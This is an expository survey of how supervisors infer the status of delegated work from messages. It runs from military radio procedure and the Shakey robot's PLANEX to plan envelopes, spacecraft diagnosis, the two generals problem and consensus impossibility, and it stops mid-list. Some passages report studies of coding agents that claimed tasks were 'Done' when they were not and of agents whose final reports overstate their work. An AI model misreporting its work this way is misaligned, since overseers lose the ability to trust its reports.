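# Monitoring Agents Through Their Messages: Inferring the Status of Delegated Work, and the Limits of Reports

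## Following delegated work through messages alone

Monitoring delegated work means finding out whether a task given to someone else has started, is under way or is finished. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as observing, measuring and verifying the "state, progress, and outcomes of a delegated task". Commanders do this with soldiers, flight controllers with spacecraft, and programmers with software agents that write code. The person in charge often cannot watch the work and has to judge it from messages, which may be late, infrequent or wrong.

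Suppose a commander orders a squad of ten soldiers to reach a hilltop, Objective Golf, by 07:00. The squad sets off at 05:30 and passes behind a ridge, after which the commander can follow it only by radio. At 07:00 a second squad is due to cross the valley below Golf under the first squad's cover, so by then the commander has to decide whether the first squad is in place. The objective and the hour come from *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003), which describes a program for tracking soldiers and robots through the reports they send. The ridge and the second squad are invented.

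The commander is the *supervisor*, the person or program that delegated the work and tracks its status. The squad is the *executor*, the person, robot or program that carries out the task. The commander wants to know the task's *execution status*, which can be not started, under way, completed or failed. A *report* is a message from an executor about its own state or progress. The *channel* is the means by which messages travel (here, a radio net), and it may lose messages, delay them or limit their number. A human or a machine can fill either role. Tomašev and colleagues consider people who delegate to AI agents, AI agents that delegate to each other, and AI agents that delegate to people.

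### Direct access and indirect execution

According to Wilkins and colleagues, earlier work on monitoring mostly dealt with an easier case, in which the program that carried out the plan, such as a robot's controller, also monitored it. This program usually had *direct access* to the internal state it needed, meaning that the monitor reads the executor's internal variables or sensors itself. For example, a controller with direct access can check whether the wheels turned by reading the wheel sensor.

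In the Army operations that Wilkins and colleagues studied, by contrast, other agents, usually humans, performed most of the actions, and the monitoring program had no access to their state. Wilkins and colleagues call this *indirect execution*. The monitor has to infer from incoming messages whether an action has begun and whether it has ended.

Automatic sensors do not remove the difficulty. If each soldier carries a GPS device that transmits its location, the commander receives far more data, but the data still travel over the channel and cover only location. An injured soldier's device may keep transmitting an accurate position with no sign of the injury. It is best to treat such a feed as machine-made reports.

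Terminology varies. Tomašev and colleagues use "direct monitoring" to mean asking the executor for a status update, which is a way of obtaining reports under the definitions above. Their closest term to direct access is "white-box" monitoring, in which the supervisor can inspect the executor's internal states and decision logic. In "black-box" monitoring, the supervisor sees only inputs, outputs and their direct consequences.

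*Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) compares the two main ways of using messages to monitor work when the supervisor lacks direct access. In *report-based monitoring*, executors send the supervisor reports for tracking, either at regular intervals or whenever their state changes. In *overhearing*, the supervisor infers status from the messages executors send each other to do their work. The commander is using report-based monitoring when the squad leader calls in from the bridge, and overhearing when the commander hears the squad leader ask a neighbouring unit to hold its fire during the crossing.

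### What a "done" message covers

At 06:58 the squad leader radios, "At Golf." Four different events led to that message, and it is stronger evidence for some than for others, so it isn't enough on its own to mark the task as completed.

| Event | In the example | What bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrived | The squad's radio operator hears it | "Roger" |
| The work began | The squad leaves its position | "Moving now" |
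| The executor believes it has finished | The squad leader concludes that this is Golf | "At Golf", or "done" |
| The intended effect exists | Soldiers on Golf can cover the valley | A look at the hilltop |

Military radio procedure separates receiving an order from understanding it and promising to carry it out. In CCEB's *ACP 125(G)*, the allied manual of voice procedure, ROGER means only "I have received your last transmission satisfactorily." A sender who also wants to know that the receiver understood the message has to request an acknowledgement. "Wilco" adds a promise to comply, but a squad can give all three replies before it starts to carry out the order.

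*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same gap in computer networks. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a small packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, because their designers wanted to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and much can go wrong between delivery and completion. The acknowledgement they wanted, "I did it", can come only from the receiving application.

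Spacecraft operators, who cannot inspect the craft in person, use more detailed status messages. The European standard for commanding spacecraft (ECSS, 2016) has separate messages for a command that the spacecraft has accepted, started, made progress with and completed. Each has a counterpart for failure, which makes eight message types in all. Acceptance means only that the command passed certain checks, for example that it arrived uncorrupted and that the service it calls on is available.

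An agent can report a task as complete without confirming that it had the intended effect. When an on-board service switches a device on, the ECSS standard requires it to send the switching command to the device's address, but the same clause does not require it to confirm that the device came on.

A "done" message is strongest as evidence that the executor believes the task is complete. (For a program, "belief" means the status it has recorded or inferred.) If the message is genuine, it also shows that the executor knew of the task and makes it likely that work began. It is evidence that the work had its intended effect only to the extent that the executor judged the situation correctly and used the same test of completion as the supervisor.

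Wilkins and colleagues ask what it means for a squad to be "at" Golf. Averaging its members' positions can give a point where nobody is standing, because a squad that follows a road around a wide curve forms a semicircle. How many soldiers must be on the hilltop depends on the mission. One can observe a valley, but an attack may need all ten. A squad leader with three soldiers on Golf and seven on the path below could therefore honestly report arrival when the commander would not consider the squad to have arrived.

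Software offers plainer cases. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent (a language model that carries out programming tasks through a series of its own actions) working on a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project). The pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy of the code. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to a different branch in the main repository, and reported "Done". It had done most of the work, but the pull request still lacked the changes.

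Evidence of whether a task had its intended effect has to come from the place where that effect should appear. Saltzer and colleagues illustrate this with file transfer. After computer B writes the received file to disk, a careful program reads the file back, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to computer A. The transfer counts as complete only if this checksum matches that of the original file. The result still travels as a message, but it is based on what the disk contains rather than on an assumption that the write succeeded. This is close to a *state check*, which inspects the world or database that the task should have changed without relying on the executor's account.

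The precaution can matter even when every stage appears to work. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined its local networks. Programmers therefore assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

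### Three assumptions about reports

A supervisor who draws any conclusion from reports assumes that the messages arrive in time, that there are enough of them, and that they are true. The commander's plan for 07:00 can fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

An accurate report can arrive too late to be useful. At 06:40 the squad finds the bridge down, and its leader radios that it will be an hour late. The ridge blocks the signal, and a relay station doesn't pass the message on until 07:05, when the second squad is already in the open. That one report would have been enough if it had reached the commander before the decision it should have informed. Delay can also make a reported position out of date. "Two kilometres short of Golf" describes where the squad was when its leader spoke, and a commander who takes it as current will underestimate the squad's progress.

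If every message gets through at once but the squad reports only on leaving and on arriving, then for up to ninety minutes the commander cannot distinguish a squad on the march from one that stopped at 06:00. More frequent reports would help, but an enemy can intercept a transmission and locate its source, so CCEB tells operators to consider whether each transmission is necessary and to keep it under 20 seconds. For teams of software agents, the main drawback of frequent reports is the bandwidth and processing they use. Kaminka and colleagues observe that such agents do not communicate continuously in practice, and that "team-members change their state while keeping quiet".

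A report can be false for several reasons, not all of them dishonest. The squad leader may misread the map and report arrival from the next hill. A leader who has fallen behind may report arrival to avoid a reprimand. CCEB also warns that an enemy may imitate a friendly station to make false reports. In each case the commander receives a *false completion report*, a report that a task is done when it is not.

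Militaries guard against imitation through authentication, in which one station challenges another to give a prearranged reply. Under CCEB's rules, operators are to ignore a station that fails three attempts. Authentication helps establish who is speaking, but it does not help with the squad leader on the wrong hill, who would easily pass the challenge.

A false completion report can be more dangerous than a missing one. If the commander hears nothing by 07:00, he or she at least has a reason to hold the second squad back or send someone to look. A false report of "At Golf" removes that reason. Asking the same leader again does not restore it, because ten reports based on one misread map provide about as much evidence as one. Extra reports also take up room on the channel, so a supervisor who demands more messages to make up for doubtful ones may delay them all.

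### What silence can mean

At 06:30 the commander has heard nothing for an hour. The squad may be marching normally with nothing to report, it may have walked into an ambush, its radio may have broken, or it may have sent a message that never arrived. Similarly, when messages from a program stop arriving, the program may still be working, it may have crashed, or the network may have lost a message it sent.

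Silence may also be deliberate. Commanders can impose radio silence to protect a force from interception, and CCEB states that a station should not break it just to answer a challenge. A direct question may therefore go unanswered even when nothing is wrong.

A missing message can have more than one explanation. The FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, official guidance for American pilots, asks them to acknowledge an instruction to change radio frequency before they switch. If a pilot switches without acknowledging it, the controller cannot know whether the pilot received the instruction or the radio failed. In spacecraft operations, silence can also result from configuration. Under the ECSS standard, a spacecraft reports successful completion only if the operator requested such reports. An operator who did not request them will receive no completion report after a success,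 just as if the transmitter had broken.

Acting on the wrong explanation creates its own problems. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a computer may seem to have crashed when its acknowledgement was only lost or delayed, in which case repeating the request creates a duplicate. Similarly, the commander who gives up on the squad and sends another to Golf may end up with both squads there, leaving the second squad unavailable where it was needed.

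An agreed schedule makes silence more informative. Suppose the squad must report every ten minutes and the radio loses one message in ten. The commander puts the chance of serious trouble that would stop all reports at 2 per cent. After one missed report, the probability of such trouble is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17 per cent. After two in a row, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1²), or about 67 per cent.

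The higher figure holds only if the radio loses each message independently. If the ridge blocks both messages, the second silence adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 17 per cent. Without a reporting schedule, a healthy squad might well have been quiet anyway, so the commander learns very little from an hour of silence.

For decades, researchers studied the problems of lost and late messages and the burden of sending enough of them. They paid less attention to whether the messages were true. Kaminka and colleagues assumed that agents were truthful because they were addressing their own teammates, and that none was trying to deceive a monitor that the team's own operator had installed. Wilkins and colleagues trusted location data from friendly units and doubted only data about the enemy. Economists, however, had long studied the principal–agent problem, in which someone who takes on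 a task has different motives from the person who assigned it and may withhold information.

Language-model agents have made the truth of reports a central concern, but older difficulties such as missing updates remain. In the experiments of *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents required to state their progress often failed to do so during a task, though they nearly always did at the end. Even a prompt and complete report may describe work that the agent did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which examined agents that had to read and review sets of files, concludes that an agent's final report is not a reliable proxy for what the agent did.

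## 1970s to 1990s: robot controllers that read their own state

Shakey was a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. It had touch sensors, a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, and it moved around a test area of seven rooms and eight doors. One computer system planned its actions, carried them out and checked the results, so the system did not depend on reports from anyone else. The system still needed to check because the robot had only a "limited ability to perceive and model its environment" (*Shakey the Robot*).

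The planning program, STRIPS, modeled the world as a set of logical statements, typically about 160, such as "the robot is in room 1". For each action, it listed the conditions required and the statements the action would make true or false. It searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the current model to one in which the goal was true.

A second program, PLANEX, supervised the plan's execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described its first version, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described an extended one. PLANEX had to handle failed actions and errors in the model. Making a new plan after every action would have been too slow. In tests by Fikes and colleagues, STRIPS took 2 to 12 minutes to find plans of four to seven actions when it could not reuse earlier plans.

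### PLANEX: conditions for the rest of the plan

PLANEX avoided most replanning by storing, for each point in the plan, the conditions under which the remaining actions would reach the goal. Fikes and colleagues call each set of conditions a *kernel*. PLANEX derives the kernels backwards:

- The last kernel contains the statements that make the goal true.
- The kernel before any action contains the conditions that the action requires, plus everything in the next kernel that the action does not itself bring about.

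In symbols, K(i) = P(i) ∪ (K(i+1) \ A(i)), where P(i) is the set of conditions that action i requires and A(i) is the set of statements it makes true. If everything in K(i) is true and each action has the effects given in its description, carrying out the plan from action i onwards will complete the task.

This example shortens a six-action scenario that Fikes worked through on paper. The robot is in room 1 with two boxes. The goal is to have box 1 next to box 2 and the robot in room 2. STRIPS produces a plan of three actions: go to box 1, push it to box 2, and go to room 2.

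| Kernel | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1, before going to box 1 | Robot and both boxes in room 1; box 1 movable; door to room 2 open |
| 2, before pushing box 1 to box 2 | Robot next to box 1; robot and both boxes in room 1; box 1 movable; door open |
| 3, before going to room 2 | Box 1 next to box 2; robot in room 1; door open |
| 4, task complete | Box 1 next to box 2; robot in room 2 |

Before each action, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel whose conditions all hold. At the start, the boxes are apart in the model, which rules out kernels 4 and 3. The robot is not next to box 1, which rules out kernel 2. Kernel 1 holds, so the robot sets off for box 1.

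On the way, the robot bumps into a box that is missing from the model. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. PLANEX then searches the kernels again. Kernel 1 is still the only one that holds, so the robot repeats the action, this time by a route around the box.

The robot reaches the place where the model puts box 1 and touches nothing. It takes another picture, which corrects the model by showing that box 1 is already next to box 2. Kernel 3 holds even though the robot never got next to box 1, because the rest of the plan no longer requires it. PLANEX therefore skips the push and sends the robot to room 2. Once it arrives, kernel 4 holds and execution stops.

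The same search therefore handles both failure and luck without a separate rule for either, because PLANEX checks how much of the plan remains rather than whether the last action succeeded.

In Fikes's longer version, the door to room 2 turns out to be closed, and no kernel holds. PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, since a short detour may lead back to the original plan. STRIPS finds five new actions that use two other doors, after which only the last action of the original plan remains.

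The closed door also shows a weakness: PLANEX had direct access to the robot's records and sensors but could still be wrong about the door. It had checked several times that the door was open, and each check had passed because it compared the kernels with the model, which was wrong. The error was discovered only when the robot reached the door.

Fikes and colleagues also tested PLANEX on the real robot. In one experiment, Shakey had to cross a second room to reach a third, but a box blocked the door between the second and third rooms. The stored plan had variables in place of particular rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill in different ones and send the robot through a fourth room without a new plan.

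Checking the kernels also took time, because a theorem-proving program had to establish each condition from the model. PLANEX reduced this work by arranging the conditions in a triangular table that showed which kernels shared conditions. In the example, one test of whether the boxes are together can eliminate both kernels 4 and 3.

PLANEX could also get stuck in a loop. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, points out that if an action's description lists an effect that the action never has, PLANEX may repeat the action for ever. Limiting the number of attempts would end the loop but not correct the description. Fikes and colleagues recognised the underlying problem and suggested removing the effect from the description, restricting the conditions under which the robot uses the action, or repairing the action itself, but they had no algorithm for any of these.

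Later planners continued to record what each part of a plan depends on. SIPE, a planning system of the 1980s, noted how long each effect had to last, so its monitor could ignore changes that did not matter to the remaining actions. However, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) assumes that new information reaches the monitor already in the form of logical statements, so another program had to interpret the sensors, the step that had caused Shakey so much trouble.

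### Plan envelopes: expected progress over time

PLANEX checks its kernels only between actions. If a robot has an hour to cross a field and has covered only a tenth of the distance after half an hour, PLANEX will not detect the problem until the action ends. In 1990, Hart, Anderson and Cohen described a remedy, called *envelopes*, for Phoenix, a program that fought forest fires in a simulation of Yellowstone National Park. Cohen, Lesser and Hart write in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving* that envelopes record a plan's expected progress so that the planner can compare it with actual progress and respond before the plan fails.

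Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992) examined a simple kind of envelope, the slack time envelope, in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*. Suppose a vehicle has 10 minutes to travel 10 km. The envelope sets the greatest distance that may remain at each moment. The vehicle need not make any progress during an initial period of slack. After that, the limit falls at a constant rate, reaching zero at the deadline.

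For a distance D, a deadline T and slack s, the limit on the remaining distance at any later time t is D × (T − t) / (T − s). With two minutes of slack, the vehicle may have at most 5 km left after six minutes. If it has 6 km left, it is outside the envelope and the planner should look for an alternative. With four minutes of slack, the limit at that point is about 6.7 km, so the same vehicle is still inside the envelope.

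More slack means fewer false alarms but later warnings. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two slow vehicles. The first leaves the envelope after six minutes and misses the deadline, so the warning gives the planner four minutes to react. The second leaves after five minutes but catches up by the eighth, so abandoning the trip would have been unnecessary. A looser envelope would avoid this false alarm but delay the warning about the first vehicle by two minutes.

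To measure this trade-off, they simulated 1,139 trips between points 70 km apart and recorded the remaining distance every 1,000 seconds. With a deadline of 15,000 seconds, 654 trips succeeded and 485 failed. One rule predicted failure if at least 60 km remained after 5,000 seconds. It caught 261 of the failures (54 per cent) and raised a false alarm on 37 of the successful trips (6 per cent), so about 88 per cent of its warnings were correct.

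Whether such a rule is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Cohen and colleagues used a standard result from signal detection theory, which says that the planner should predict failure when:

P(distance left | failure) / P(distance left | success) > [P(success) / P(failure)] × [(V₀ + C₁) / (V₁ + C₀)]

Here V₀ is the value of correctly staying silent, C₁ the penalty for a false alarm, V₁ the value of a correct warning and C₀ the penalty for missing a failure. If the last bracket equals 1, the threshold for these trips is 654/485, or about 1.35. A distance then justifies a warning only if it is at least 1.35 times as common among failing trips as among successful ones. If the bracket equals 5, because false alarms carry a heavy penalty, the threshold rises to about 6.7.

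The distances that met this test at each moment formed a roughly straight line when plotted. This explains why a straight-edged envelope, which Phoenix's designers had originally drawn by guesswork, performed well. The result applies to these simulated trips, and an action that progresses in bursts might need a different shape.

They also worked out how to set the slack without drawing envelopes by hand. In their model, a vehicle either advances one unit in each interval or does not move. If it has three units to go, four intervals left and an even chance of moving in each, it arrives on time with probability 5/16, or about 31 per cent. The planner can use such probabilities to decide when a warning is worthwhile. In *Monitoring progress with dynamic programming envelopes*, St Amant, Kuwata and Cohen later calculated the decisions in advance and stored them in a table for the monitor to look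 up.

The planner used the same limited processing time for monitoring, planning and communication, so checking progress more often left less time for fighting the fire.

### The Remote Agent: inferring the state of devices

An envelope can show that something is wrong without showing the cause. A spacecraft far from Earth may need to find the cause itself. NASA tested software for this, called the Remote Agent, on Deep Space One, which flew from 1998 to 2001. The Remote Agent included a diagnostic program named Livingstone.

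The program's method is a form of model-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter set out in 1987 and Fritz summarises. The program starts with a formal description of how a set of devices behaves when they work. It assumes that they all work, predicts what the sensors should read, and compares this with the actual readings. If the two conflict, it looks for a set of faults that would remove the conflict if assumed.

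Suppose the program commands a valve to open, but a flow sensor behind it still reads zero. According to the description, a working valve that receives this command lets fuel through, and a working sensor detects the fuel. So if the valve received the command, either it is stuck, the sensor has failed, or both.

Reiter's method selects explanations with no unnecessary faults, so it leaves out the double failure. Probabilities can help choose between the other two. If one valve in 1,000 sticks, one sensor in 100 fails, and either fault would produce a reading of zero, a failed sensor is about ten times as likely as a stuck valve. The most likely explanation is therefore that the valve opened as commanded, even though the only direct reading suggests it did not.

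Reiter's original method considers a single moment, whereas Livingstone tracked devices over time. It represented each device by variables with a limited set of values, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck" for a valve. Its model specified how commands and faults could change these values from one moment to the next. Livingstone then identified the sequences of states that fitted the commands it had issued and the readings it had received.

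Later evidence can therefore settle an earlier question. If the program opens a second valve that feeds the same pipe and the sensor detects a flow, the sensor works, and the remaining explanation is that the first valve is stuck. This assumes that the model does not allow a failed sensor to recover. Similarly, if the program turns on a heater and the temperature does not rise, the switch, the heater or the thermometer may be at fault. Measuring the current through the heater would narrow the choice.

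Livingstone also selected commands to put the spacecraft into a desired state, for example by using the second valve in place of the first. Fritz notes that Livingstone considered only changes it could make in one step, and that many recoveries need more than one. Operators on Earth had much less information, and the same mission tested simple status tones to indicate whether the spacecraft needed attention.

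Livingstone's method can confirm that a device came on after the command to switch it on, a confirmation that the European spacecraft standard does not require. This works only if some sensor reading depends on whether the device is on and the model describes that dependence correctly.

### What direct access provides

A monitor with direct access can take readings often and at any time. Wilkins and colleagues built a robot system that used both onboard state and messages from teammates, and its monitoring processes ran at least once a second. The commander waiting for news of the squad at Objective Golf could not expect radio reports nearly that often.

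Direct access also removes the need to trust a separate reporter, who might hide a problem to avoid a reprimand or leave out a detail that seems minor. A wheel sensor can still be faulty.

The third advantage is that the monitor can test a suspicion at once. Shakey took a picture when a box was not where its model indicated. Fritz describes GRIPE, a 1986 system that planned such tests in advance by adding sensing actions to a plan, along with the readings to expect if all was well. But a robot may have to turn its camera or cross a room before it can look at a door, and later researchers pointed out that sensing actions may therefore need plans of their own.

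A controller with direct access to a robot's sensors can still get inaccurate readings. Fikes warned that Shakey's sensor data might be wrong and that small mechanical errors could build up as a plan went on. Even when the readings are accurate, the controller must infer an action's effect from them. A wheel sensor can correctly show that the wheels turned while the robot slips on the spot. To conclude that the robot moved, the monitor needs either a model of how wheels move robots or another sensor that measures position.

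The contrast with message-based monitoring is therefore partly one of degree, since even Shakey's direct access to its sensor readings depended on a radio link to the computer. Phoenix had a similar division inside each simulated bulldozer. *Distributed Planning for Dynamic Environments in the Presence of Time Constraints* (Conry, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) explains that fast reflexes could stop a bulldozer before it drove into a fire. The reflex then set a flag, in effect a brief message to the bulldozer's planning component, which learned of the stop only at its next scheduled status check.

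At the level above, the Phoenix "fireboss" directed the bulldozers but had no sensors, so it followed events entirely through their messages. It could still compare progress with expectations, because an envelope needs only a time and a measure of progress, which can come from a sensor or a report. The source affects how much can go wrong before the figure reaches the monitor and how easily the monitor can check it.

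| | Direct access | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Update rate | The monitor decides, within the limits of its sensors and processing time | The executor or an agreed schedule decides, within the limits of the channel |
| Delay | Usually short, though some checks wait until an action ends | The executor must notice the event and send a message, and the channel must deliver it |
| Meaning of silence | A missing reading suggests a fault in the sensor or its connection | The executor may have nothing to report, may have failed or may be silent on purpose, or the channel may have lost a message |
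| Source of error | Noisy sensors and an incorrect model | The same errors on the executor's side, plus mistaken or dishonest reports and faults in the channel |
| Possible remedy | Read again, use another sensor, or try an action whose result will settle the question | Ask again, request evidence, or send someone to look |

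## 1975 to 1996: what messages can establish when they may be lost or delayed

A supervisor who doubts a report, or has not received one, can ask again, but the same channel may also lose or delay the question or the answer. From the 1970s, researchers in computer networks and databases studied what such exchanges can establish. Most of their models allowed for lost or late messages and for crashes, but not for lies.

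### The two generals

*Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications* (Akkoyunlu, Ekanandham and Huber, 1975) illustrated the basic difficulty with two groups of gangsters who need to act together. *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) replaced the gangsters with generals, and this version became standard.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will therefore attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the messenger may get lost or be captured. On this night, every messenger gets through.

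1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. B would not attack without the message, so A cannot yet attack.
2. B sends an acknowledgement, and it arrives. A now knows that B has the plan. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and without it A would stay put. So B cannot yet attack.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. B receives it, but A does not know that, and A is now as uncertain as B was a moment earlier.

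More messages do not help, because the sender of the last one never knows whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove this by contradiction. Suppose that under some protocol the generals attack after k + 1 messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. Since the protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other would attack too, so k messages are enough. By the same argument, k − 1 messages are enough, and so on down to none. But with no messages, B has never heard of the plan and will not attack, so no such protocol exists.

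A protocol that ensures that neither general attacks alone therefore never leads to any attack, even when nothing goes wrong. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals still cannot attack if the protocol drops the requirement of simultaneity and only guarantees that, once one of them attacks, the other eventually will too.

The generals can make it highly likely that they attack together. Suppose each messenger has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others. General A sends three at once and attacks at dawn regardless, and General B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone only if all three fail, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Sending more messengers lowers the risk further but never to zero.

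### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' failure by what each general can know. They say that a person or program *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what they have observed. If General A sends a message and hears nothing back, A has observed the same things whether the messenger arrived or died on the way. So A does not know that B has the message, even if B has it.

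Knowledge in a group comes in levels. Write E(p) for "everyone in the group knows p". Then E(E(p)), or E²(p), means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on upwards. A fact is *common knowledge* if all the levels hold:

C(p) = E(p) and E²(p) and E³(p) and so on without end

If a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, then whenever they attack, the attack must be common knowledge between them. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other knows, so no finite number of messages is enough. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any message.

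The result also holds if every message arrives but may take any length of time. Halpern notes in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that a single message's arrival can therefore never become common knowledge.

Even a small uncertainty about delay can prevent common knowledge. In another example from Halpern and Moses, R2 sends D2 a message that arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, say one minute. R2 sends it at 12:00 without stating the time. By 12:01, R2 can be sure that D2 has it. But if D2 received it at 12:01, then for all D2 can tell, R2 sent it at 12:01 and will not be sure of its delivery until 12:02. Because R2 cannot rule this out, it cannot be sure before 12:02 that D2 knows that R2 knows D2 has the message. Each further level of knowledge takes another minute, so R2 and D2 never reach common knowledge that the message was delivered.

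R2 and D2 can attain common knowledge that a message was sent if they share an accurate clock and delivery within a minute is guaranteed. R2 adds "I am sending this at 12:00" to the message, and at 12:01 it becomes common knowledge that R2 sent it. The delay is as uncertain as before, but both know that the message must have arrived by then. The generals cannot use this method because they have no such guarantee of delivery.

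Real clocks never agree perfectly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot attain common knowledge of anything new. They point out that such systems still coordinate, because most tasks need only something weaker. If a broadcast reaches every computer within the same two seconds, the computers can all act within two seconds of each other. Databases that keep copies of the same records often work this way, so a new transaction may appear in some copies shortly before it appears in others.

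### One report is often enough

Most supervision is easier than the generals' problem because only one side has to be sure. If the squad leader radios "At Golf", and the report is true and arrives, the commander knows that the squad is in place. The commander could learn more from further messages about what the squad leader knows, but not about the squad's position on the hilltop.

| Last message to arrive | What its receiver now knows | What its sender does not know |
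|---|---|---|
| Squad leader: "At Golf" | The squad is on Golf | Whether the commander knows this |
| Commander: "Roger" | The commander knows that the squad is on Golf | Whether the squad leader knows that the report arrived |
| Squad leader: "Your roger received" | The squad leader knows that the report arrived | Whether the commander received this last message |

The squad leader can deal with the uncertainty in the top row by repeating "At Golf" until a "Roger" comes back. If the commander's "Roger" is lost, the commander hears the same report again, which uses some airtime but does no other harm. The exchange can stop once the squad leader hears a "Roger", provided nobody's safety depends on the commander knowing that it arrived.

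Sometimes it does. Suppose the squad on Golf should open fire, and so give away its position, only if the second squad is about to cross the valley, and the second squad should cross only if the squad on Golf is about to open fire. Each squad needs to be sure that the other will act, and no exchange of messages over an unreliable radio net can make them sure. The commander could order the second squad to wait until it hears firing from the hilltop. The second squad would then not need the radio to know when to cross, but the squad on Golf would bear the risk of acting first.

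### Crashed or only slow

The argument about the generals does not cover the case where a general dies. In practice, a supervisor who hears nothing also has to consider that the executor may have stopped working altogether.

Programs often deal with this by sending *heartbeats*, messages at fixed intervals that show the sender is still running. The monitor sets a *timeout*, the length of silence after which it treats the sender as failed or late. If there is no limit on how long a message may take, no timeout is safe. Suppose the timeout is one minute. The executor might crash just after sending a heartbeat, or it might keep running while the network delays all its later heartbeats for more than a minute. When the minute ends, the monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule based on those messages must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one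 of them. A longer timeout fails in the same way, because a message may take longer still.

This argument holds even if no messages are lost, provided there is no limit on how long they can be delayed. A monitor can still judge a crash more or less likely based on how long messages usually take, and later programs for tracking teams used silence as evidence in this way.

### What the 1985 theorem proves

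The best-known result in this field comes from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985). It is easy to read too much into the theorem, which concerns only *consensus*, in which several programs must agree on a single value.

Two or more programs each start with either 0 or 1. A program that has decided on a value cannot change it, and no two programs may decide differently. Both 0 and 1 must be possible outcomes, which rules out the trivial protocol of always choosing 0.

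Unlike the generals' messengers, the network in this model delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though it may delay messages for any length of time and deliver them in any order. At most one program may crash, without warning. The programs are deterministic and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they have no other way to detect a crash.

Fischer and colleagues proved that every protocol of this kind has at least one possible run in which no program ever decides. The proof has two steps.

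The first step shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed it. Some starting positions would then lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one program's value at a time can turn any starting position into any other, so at some point a single change would switch the outcome. But the program whose value changed might have crashed before sending anything. The others would then have the same information in both positions and would have to reach the same decision, which contradicts the switch in outcome.

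The second step of the proof shows that the outcome can stay open forever. Otherwise, at some point the order of two steps would settle it. If two different programs take those steps, the order makes no difference, because neither program has yet received a message about the other's step. If one program takes both, the remaining programs must be able to decide without it, since it may have crashed. They have no information about which step it took first, so their decision cannot depend on the order. An unlucky pattern of delays can therefore keep the programs from ever reaching a decision, even if every message is eventually delivered.

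The theorem still allows a supervisor to learn that a task is done. In the same model, a "done" message always reaches a working supervisor eventually, and the supervisor can act on it without anyone's agreement. Fischer and colleagues assume at the outset that a monitor cannot tell a dead program from a slow one, so the theorem does not prove this. They also caution that such problems may still be "solved" in practice. Their result shows that a solution needs some assumption about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

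They also describe a protocol that does work in their model if more than half of the programs are running at the start and none of them crashes later. The problem arises when a program crashes at a bad moment during the exchange.

The theorem does matter to supervision when several monitors must reach the same verdict. Suppose three monitors watch one executor and must agree on whether to replace it. If one crashes at the wrong moment, the other two may wait forever. Databases face the same problem when they must either all record a transaction or all discard it. In two-phase commit, a common method, a coordinating program asks each database whether it can record the transaction. A database that answers yes must then wait for the verdict. If the coordinator stops responding during that wait, the database can't safely record the transaction or discard it. Fischer and colleagues call such an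 interval a "window of vulnerability" and conclude that every commit protocol has one if it makes no assumptions about timing.

### Failure detectors

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) asks how much information about crashes would be enough to get round the theorem. In this model, each program has a *failure detector*, a component that keeps a list of the programs it currently "suspects", meaning that it treats them as crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may take a program off it again. Two properties describe how good a detector is:

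- *Completeness* means that crashes do not go unnoticed. In the strong form, every program that crashes eventually appears on the list of every working program and stays there.
- *Accuracy* limits false suspicion. In the strong form, no program appears on any list before it has crashed. In the weakest form that Chandra and Toueg consider, there is eventually at least one working program that no other working program suspects.

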